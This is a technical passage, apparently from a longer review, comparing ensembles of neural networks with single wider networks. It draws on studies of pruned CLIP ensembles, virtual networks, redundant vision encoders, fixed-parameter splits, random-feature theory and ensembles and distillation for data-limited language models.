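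One experiment comes closest to testing whether a network's removable parts can serve as an ensemble, because it used no further training. Gabetni and colleagues took OpenCLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with captions, and removed an average of two heads per layer. Across nine image collections, the intact model had an average accuracy of 73.7%, and one pruned version had 71.9%. An ensemble averaging three pruned versions had 74.0%, about a third of a percentage point more than the intact model.

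The ensemble was also much better calibrated than the intact model, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy falling from 8.7 percentage points to 3.5. But pruning alone reduced the gap to 4.0, as did temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number. Averaging over the pruned versions therefore explains only a small part of the improvement.

### Virtual networks

Hurtik and colleagues make ensemble members by recombining parts of two networks. They divide a ResNet-20, a small residual network, into 11 blocks and create two sets of these blocks with different starting weights. At each position, a "virtual" network uses the block from one set or the other, which allows 2¹¹, or 2,048, combinations. They choose ten or twenty at random, train them together and average their outputs.

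The number of stored weights doesn't grow as they add virtual networks, but the amount of computation does. The results on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Time per batch of 50 images | Training time per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.27 million | 91.7% | 4 ms | 18 s |
| Two separate networks | 0.54 million | 92.8% | 8 ms | 36 s |
| Four separate networks | 1.08 million | 93.4% | 15 ms | 72 s |
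| Ten virtual networks | 0.54 million | 93.3% | 28 ms | 121 s |
| Twenty virtual networks | 0.54 million | 93.4% | 53 ms | 230 s |

Twenty virtual networks matched the accuracy of four separate ones while using half the parameters, but took more than three times as long both to train and to run. The accuracies are the best of ten runs, so differences of a tenth of a point have little significance. On a version of CIFAR-100 with very few examples of some classes, twenty virtual networks reached 40.7%, between two separate networks (39.5%) and four (41.3%). The virtual networks disagreed on 29% of those images and the separate ones on 52%, which is consistent with shared blocks leading to shared mistakes.

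Joint training also caused problems for Hurtik and colleagues. When they trained only on the loss of the combined answer, learning was slow and accuracy was poor. They therefore added the loss of each virtual network, weighted by 0.15. With twenty networks, the individual losses have a total weight of 3, compared with 1 for the combined answer. When they also rewarded the networks for differing, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. They suggest that this reward prevented the networks from giving the right answer.

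Some of the benefit came from better individual networks rather than from averaging. With MobileNetV3, a design for phones, a network trained alone reached 70.3% on CIFAR-10, the best of twenty virtual networks reached 75.4%, and all twenty together reached 80.5%. Picking the best of twenty exaggerates the improvement in a typical member, but sharing blocks still seems to have helped the members learn, perhaps because each block has to work with inputs from several other blocks. The effect was much smaller with ResNet-20, where the best virtual network reached 92.1%.

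It is unclear whether virtual networks give better estimates of uncertainty. Hurtik and colleagues argue that their members are less overconfident when wrong, because they agree on the label more often than separate networks do, but their probabilities differ more. Differences between members don't show whether their confidence is justified, however. Testing that requires comparing the confidence of the combined answer with how often it is right, as Gabetni and colleagues did.

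### Several vision encoders in one model

Some language models that answer questions about images contain several vision encoders, networks that turn an image into a form the language model can use. Each encoder is trained separately, often for a different purpose, such as matching images with captions or finding the outlines of objects. Engineers combine them in the hope that each will capture something the others miss. Wang, Mao and colleagues found that many of these encoders could be removed with little loss of performance (*Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders*, 2025, ICLR 2026).

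They replaced the output of one or more encoders with zeros, without retraining, and tested every combination. The table shows average scores for Eagle-X5 7B, which has five encoders, when they kept the most useful ones:

| Encoders kept | General questions | Text and charts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 64.9 |
| 3 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 64.2 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| 1 | 64.6 | 10.7 | 46.5 |

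Two encoders kept 96% of the overall score. Removing SigLIP, one of the four encoders in Cambrian-1 8B, improved the overall score from 63.0 to 65.3 and the score on tasks that depend heavily on visual detail from 56.7 to 65.8. Apparently, the other encoders gave the language model better information, and SigLIP's output interfered with it.

Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the missing encoders' outputs with their average value instead of zeros. Eagle-X4 8B Plus, a related model with four encoders, scored 66.3 with all four on a test of reading text in photographs. With only one encoder left, it scored 10.7 when zeros replaced the others' outputs and 66.0 when averages did. Most of the collapse with zeros must have come from giving the language model an input unlike anything in its training, rather than from losing information. The results for text and charts therefore don't establish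 that reading needs at least two encoders.

The same problem affects their measure of how much each encoder contributes, which is the proportion of the score that the model loses without it. For example, they report that removing the EVA-02 encoder from Eagle-X4 8B Plus lowers the score on text and charts by 93%. That figure also comes from using zeros, so it may greatly overstate how much information only EVA-02 can provide. DeepSeek-VL 7B lost about a fifth of its overall score when either of its two encoders was replaced with zeros. The encoders may be complementary, but the loss may also be partly an effect of the zeros.

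Wang and colleagues suggest that the encoders have become similar because they learned from overlapping collections of images, which would make them duplicates. But an encoder can also be removable because the language model hardly uses it, and they found some evidence for this in Eagle-X5 7B. The language model distributed its attention over the image in much the same way with only EVA-02 active as with all five encoders, but the similarity was much lower when any other encoder was active alone. The other four encoders may therefore contain different information that the model never learned to use.

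Training the encoders separately was therefore not enough to make them work like an ensemble. The encoders don't each produce an answer. The language model combines their outputs into a single answer, and it learns how to combine them by reducing that answer's error. Once one encoder provides enough information for most training questions, further training does little to make the model use the others, just as it does little to make a network learn about windows if the network already recognises cars by their wheels.

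## One large network against several smaller ones

If the parts of a large network already worked like an ensemble, splitting it into separate smaller networks would not reduce error, and averaging several large networks would reduce it only slightly. Researchers can test both predictions by training the networks and comparing their errors, without analyzing their internals.

The result of comparing one large network with several smaller ones depends on which resources are held equal. People often compare an ensemble with one of its members, but M members need M times the storage and training computation, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) points out. A fairer test gives both sides the same number of parameters. This also makes the computation per answer roughly equal, although the training computation can still differ if one side makes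 more passes through the data. The amount of data is a separate limit, because more computation doesn't add new examples.

Several small networks can have more neurons in total than one large network with the same number of parameters. Connecting 100 neurons to another 100 takes 10,000 connections, while connecting 50 to 50 takes 2,500. Four networks of half the width therefore have about as many parameters as one network of full width, but twice as many neurons per layer in total. Together they are like a single network of twice the full width without the connections between the four groups.

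### Splitting a fixed number of parameters

*Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov, 2020) compared single networks with ensembles of thinner networks that had the same total number of parameters. The experiments used VGG and WideResNet, a wide residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a transformer for German-to-English translation. The ensemble members differed from the single network only in width. Every image network trained for 200 passes through the data, so training an ensemble took roughly as much computation as training the single network.

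On CIFAR-100, a single WideResNet of the usual size (36.8 million parameters) reached 80.6% accuracy, while an ensemble of sixteen networks, each a quarter as wide, reached 82.5%. Splitting one network into several smaller ones helped all three designs at their usual sizes and often at sizes several times smaller, failing to help only at the smallest parameter budgets. As the budget grew, the best ensemble had both more members and larger ones.

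This is likely because accuracy levels off as a network widens. Beyond that point, narrowing the network reduces its accuracy only slightly, and averaging the outputs of several narrower networks more than makes up for the loss. If the original network is small, its narrower versions make many of the same mistakes, which averaging can't correct.

Poor training settings could have held back the large networks, so Chirkova and colleagues tuned the settings for each network size. This mostly helped the larger image networks. After tuning, the best ensembles had fewer, larger members, but splitting one large network into several smaller ones still helped. A more careful search for WideResNet settings gave the same result. Both searches optimized the settings for a single network, so they probably understated how well the ensembles could perform.

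The advantage appeared in cross-entropy after temperature scaling as well as in accuracy. A wide network therefore benefits less from its parameters than separate networks could with the same total number.

### Matching an ensemble with a wider network

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether a large enough single network can match an ensemble. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one WideResNet-18-4 on CIFAR-10, using the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer. Both scored 0.084 on ordinary test images and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set on which networks do worse.

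The two approaches also improved predictions on mostly the same images. For each image, Abe and colleagues measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single ResNet-18. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the newer ones, about as high as one would expect between two ensembles with equal scores.

The researchers found no special benefit for unfamiliar images either. Ensemble members disagree more about such images, but each member is also less certain about them. Among images on which individual members were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones.

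In a larger comparison, a single network's accuracy on familiar images predicted its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Ensembles followed the same trend, even when they mixed different designs. An ensemble was only as accurate on unfamiliar images as expected of a single network with the same accuracy on familiar ones.

These results are compatible with those of Chirkova and colleagues, because Abe and colleagues matched performance rather than size. Their WideResNet was four times as wide as a ResNet-18, so it had roughly sixteen times as many parameters, while the ensemble had four times as many. The single network therefore needed about four times as many parameters as the ensemble to match its performance. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve performance, and note that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

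### Averaging away the effect of starting weights

An earlier theory helps explain both results. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, trained networks of different sizes to tell odd from even handwritten digits. The test error peaked at the size where a network could just fit the 10,000 training images, then slowly fell as the networks grew. But when they averaged 20 networks with different starting weights, the error was almost the same at every size above the peak. In this task, nearly all the benefit of a larger network came from reducing the variation caused by starting weights, which averaging could do just as well.

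Geiger and colleagues argue that a network's output typically differs from the average over many training runs by an amount proportional to N^(−1/4), where N is the number of parameters. Since N grows roughly as the square of the width, the difference shrinks as width^(−1/2), as it would if the network averaged a number of independent estimates proportional to its width.

As in the earlier example of close calls, the extra classification error is proportional to the square of this deviation, and so to 1/width. Averaging n separately trained networks divides this extra error by n.

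This lets us calculate the effect of splitting a network without changing the total number of parameters. The table uses the widths of the WideResNets in the CIFAR-100 comparison and sets the variance of the largest network to 1.

| Networks | Width of each | Total width | Variance of each | Variance of their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 80 | 320 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 40 | 640 | 4 | 0.25 |

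Each thin network varies more, but averaging over so many of them more than makes up for it. The same reasoning fits the comparison by Abe and colleagues, since making a network four times as wide divides the variance by four, and so does averaging four networks of the original width. If the theory is right, a wide network gets a benefit like an ensemble's but needs more parameters to get it.

The calculation assumes that width affects only the variance. Real narrow networks can also have more bias, as Doimo found in experiments on CIFAR images, and averaging doesn't remove bias. Splitting should therefore stop helping once the members become too small. Geiger and colleagues recommend averaging several networks that are just large enough to be safely past the peak in error.

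### When an ensemble equals one wider model

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove that averaging several random-feature models leads to the same predictions as widening one. A random-feature model has one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and never change, so each hidden neuron supplies a fixed feature. Training adjusts only the outgoing weights, which determine how these features are combined.

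Dern and colleagues' main result applies when a model has more features than training examples, so that it can fit every example exactly. Many sets of outgoing weights would do this, and training finds the set with the smallest sum of squares. The model's prediction for a new input then equals the prediction of an infinitely wide model plus a deviation that depends on its random features. They prove that this deviation averages to zero. An infinite ensemble of models that each have more features than training examples therefore makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model, however wide its members are.

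With a limited budget, we can compare M models with D features each to one model with all MD features. Both have the same average prediction, so they differ only in variance. Averaging M models divides the variance by M. Using M times as many features in one model has nearly the same effect, because the variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of features. The number of trained parameters here is proportional to the width, not its square, so splitting the features among several models no longer has the advantage shown in the table.

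For features with a Gaussian distribution, Dern and colleagues show that the variance is exactly proportional to 1/(D − P − 1), where D is the number of features and P is the number of training examples. With 100 examples, the average of four models with 200 features each has variance proportional to 1/(4 × 99) = 1/396, while one model with 800 features has variance proportional to 1/699. The ensemble's variance is almost 1.8 times as large. If each of the four models has 2,000 features instead, the ensemble's variance is only 4% larger than that of one model with 8,000 features. In this setting, splitting a large model into smaller ones can do harm if the smaller models are barely large enough to fit the data.

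The proof also assumes squared error, the same training examples for every member, and little or no penalty on large weights. With a small penalty, the two infinite models can differ by at most an amount proportional to the penalty. If there are fewer features than examples, the equivalence no longer holds, and averaging acts more like a penalty on large weights.

The most important assumption is that training doesn't change the features. In the earlier example of recognising cars, a random-feature model would have features that respond partly to wheels and partly to windows, and a wider model would have more of them. A network that learns its features may learn to detect only wheels, even with plenty of spare neurons, so averaging it with a second network can add features that widening it might not.

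How well the assumption approximates a network depends on the network. Geiger and colleagues also rely on a theory in which the features of an extremely wide network barely change during training. Ordinary networks do learn features, and the separately trained ResNet-34s that Allen-Zhu and Li studied learned different ones. We therefore can't use the theorem to determine whether ensembles of such networks have an advantage.

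Dern and colleagues also tested trained neural networks on 12,000 records of California house prices, and found that ensembles of three-layer networks did about as well as single larger networks with the same total number of parameters. They conclude that ensembles offer no meaningful advantage in accuracy, which agrees with earlier image studies such as the one by Abe and colleagues. But Chirkova and colleagues found that splitting a large network into several smaller ones did help on CIFAR-100, so the answer may depend on the task. The house-price data may contain fewer alternative features to learn than photographs do, or differences in starting weights may have caused too little of the error for averaging to matter.

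Under this theory, if the average model is the infinitely wide one, the variance among members' predictions measures how far a finite model's prediction typically is from the infinite model's. This fits the finding by Abe and colleagues that ensembling and widening improved predictions for the same images. The variance doesn't necessarily measure how much the model would learn from more data, though people often interpret disagreement between members that way.

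### Language models with limited data

The computation used to train language models has been growing much faster than the supply of web text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) therefore asked how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of text if computation were unlimited. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens (words or word fragments).

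With the usual training settings, making more passes through the text or using a larger model eventually increased the loss on new text. Much stronger weight decay, up to 32 times the usual amount, fixed this problem. The loss then fell steadily with the number of parameters N, measured in billions:

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

Even an infinitely large model should not reach a loss below about 3.43. The researchers then trained several models separately, with different starting weights and a different order of the text, and averaged their logits. As the number of models K grew, the loss again approached a limit, and its excess over that limit was roughly proportional to 1/K.

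| Approach | Loss |
|---|---|
| One model with the usual weight decay, best result | 3.75 |
| One model with tuned weight decay, limit as it grows | 3.43 |
| Models of 300 million parameters with the best settings for one model, limit as their number grows | 3.34 |
| Models of 300 million parameters with settings chosen for the ensemble, limit as their number grows | 3.27 |
| Limit as both the number of models and their size grow | 3.17 |

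Three models of 300 million parameters each were enough to beat the estimated limit for a single model. On three multiple-choice tests, five of these models (1.5 billion parameters in total) averaged 63.0%, compared with 60.7% for one model with 1.4 billion. With a total of 600 million parameters, one model scored 60.0%, two scored 60.4% and four scored 59.1%. The standard errors were about 0.7 points, so the evidence for splitting parameters among several models is clear only at the larger total.

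Training two models with 300 million parameters each took about twice as much computation as training one with 600 million, even though the total number of parameters was the same. This was because the best single model with 300 million parameters made 16 passes through the text, while the best with 600 million made eight. The researchers had already tried more passes for the larger model and found no improvement, so the extra computation would not have helped it.

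Kim and colleagues found that ensembles did best when their members made twice as many passes through the text and used half as much weight decay as the best single model. A 300-million-parameter model trained this way had a loss of 3.71, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size, but eight of them together reached 3.32. By the cross-entropy version of Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, the members' disagreement lowered the ensemble's loss by about 0.39, which more than made up for their higher individual losses.

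These results conflict with what the random-feature theory would predict if it applied to language models. An infinite ensemble should match one infinitely wide model, but the estimated limits were 3.27 for the ensemble and 3.43 for the single model. The size of the members shouldn't matter either, but ensembles of 150-million-parameter models had a limit above 3.43, and ensembles of larger models had lower limits. Language models learn their features, and these models also used strong weight decay, so at least two of the theory's assumptions fail. The experiment doesn't show which failure matters more. Kim and colleagues favour Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation that separate models learn different features.

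The limits are uncertain. The curve for a single model has three unknowns, which the researchers estimated from only four model sizes. Repeating the fit with two other sets of training runs changed the limit by at most 0.02, so random variation is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.16. The shape of the models is a larger concern. The model with 600 million parameters had 24 layers, but the one with 1.4 billion had only 16, and a deeper design might have lowered the limit. The estimate of 3.17 is even less certain because it comes from fitting a curve to estimated limits.

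Some evidence doesn't depend on these limits. Kim and colleagues estimated how much more text the usual approach would need to match their best models: 2.09 times as much for one tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters and 3.75 times as much for an ensemble of five. They found similar advantages with up to 1.6 billion tokens, still far less text than commercial language models use.

Averaging also helped a larger model already trained on much more text. Kim and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B further on four billion tokens of mathematical text. The average score on three mathematics tests rose from 35.8% for one copy to 38.8% for two, 40.4% for four and 40.6% for eight. They also averaged the weights of the eight copies to make a single network, which scored 41.3%. Averaging the weights of models trained separately from scratch produced a network that did little better than guessing.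 Copies of one trained model probably stay similar enough to combine, while separately trained models can use quite different weights for the same job.

### Separate training and extra capacity

A wide network and an ensemble differ in how they learn as well as in how many connections they have. Kim and colleagues separated these two differences in an early experiment by running ten models in parallel and training them together on the loss of their averaged answer. This made the models one large network with averaging built in, and it did only 0.02 better than a single model. Eight separately trained models beat the best single model by 0.25, so parallel parts and averaging were not enough to produce the ensemble's gain. The comparison is rough because Kim and colleagues did not report tuning the joint training as carefully, but the difference is large.

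Ensembles whose members had the same starting weights but were trained on the text in different orders still got most of the benefit, and did slightly better than ensembles whose members differed only in starting weights. Training runs can therefore diverge even when they start from the same weights.

Training several smaller networks separately is most likely to help when a single training run misses useful features that a wider network would also miss. Separate training can then add information as well as reduce variance. It helps less if a wider network would learn the missing features, or if the smaller networks are too small to learn them.

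Kim and colleagues also tested whether a small network could hold what the ensemble had learned. They used distillation, in which a new "student" model learns from the output of one or more trained "teacher" models. Eight teachers with 300 million parameters each generated new text. The researchers then trained one student, the same size as each teacher, on nine batches of generated text for every batch of original text.

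| Model | Parameters in use | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model trained normally | 300 million | 3.57 |
| Student of one model | 300 million | 3.43 |
| Student of eight models | 300 million | 3.36 |
| Ensemble of eight models | 2.4 billion | 3.32 |

The student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model, with an eighth of the ensemble's parameters. It also beat the estimated limit of what enlarging a single model could achieve. A network with 300 million parameters therefore had enough capacity for most of the ensemble's advantage, but ordinary training on the limited text had not achieved this.

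Some of the student's improvement did not depend on having eight teachers, since a student with one teacher reached a loss of 3.43, more than half of the way from the best single model to the ensemble. It did better than its own teacher, which had a loss of 3.71. Mixing in the original text was essential, because a student that saw only generated text had a loss of 4.07. Allen-Zhu and Li interpret learning from a single teacher as a hidden form of ensembling, in which the student combines the teacher's features with those it would have learned from its own starting weights. The generated text may also make it harder for the student to memorise the original. The improvement from 3.43 to 3.36 is better evidence for the value of several teachers, although the student with eight teachers also trained on about two and a half times as much text in total.

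Distillation reduces the compute needed to run the final model, but not the compute needed to train it. The student distilled from eight models processed 33.4 billion tokens, counting repetitions, about ten times as many as a model that made 16 passes through the original text. The eight teachers also had to be trained first and then generate ten billion tokens of new text.
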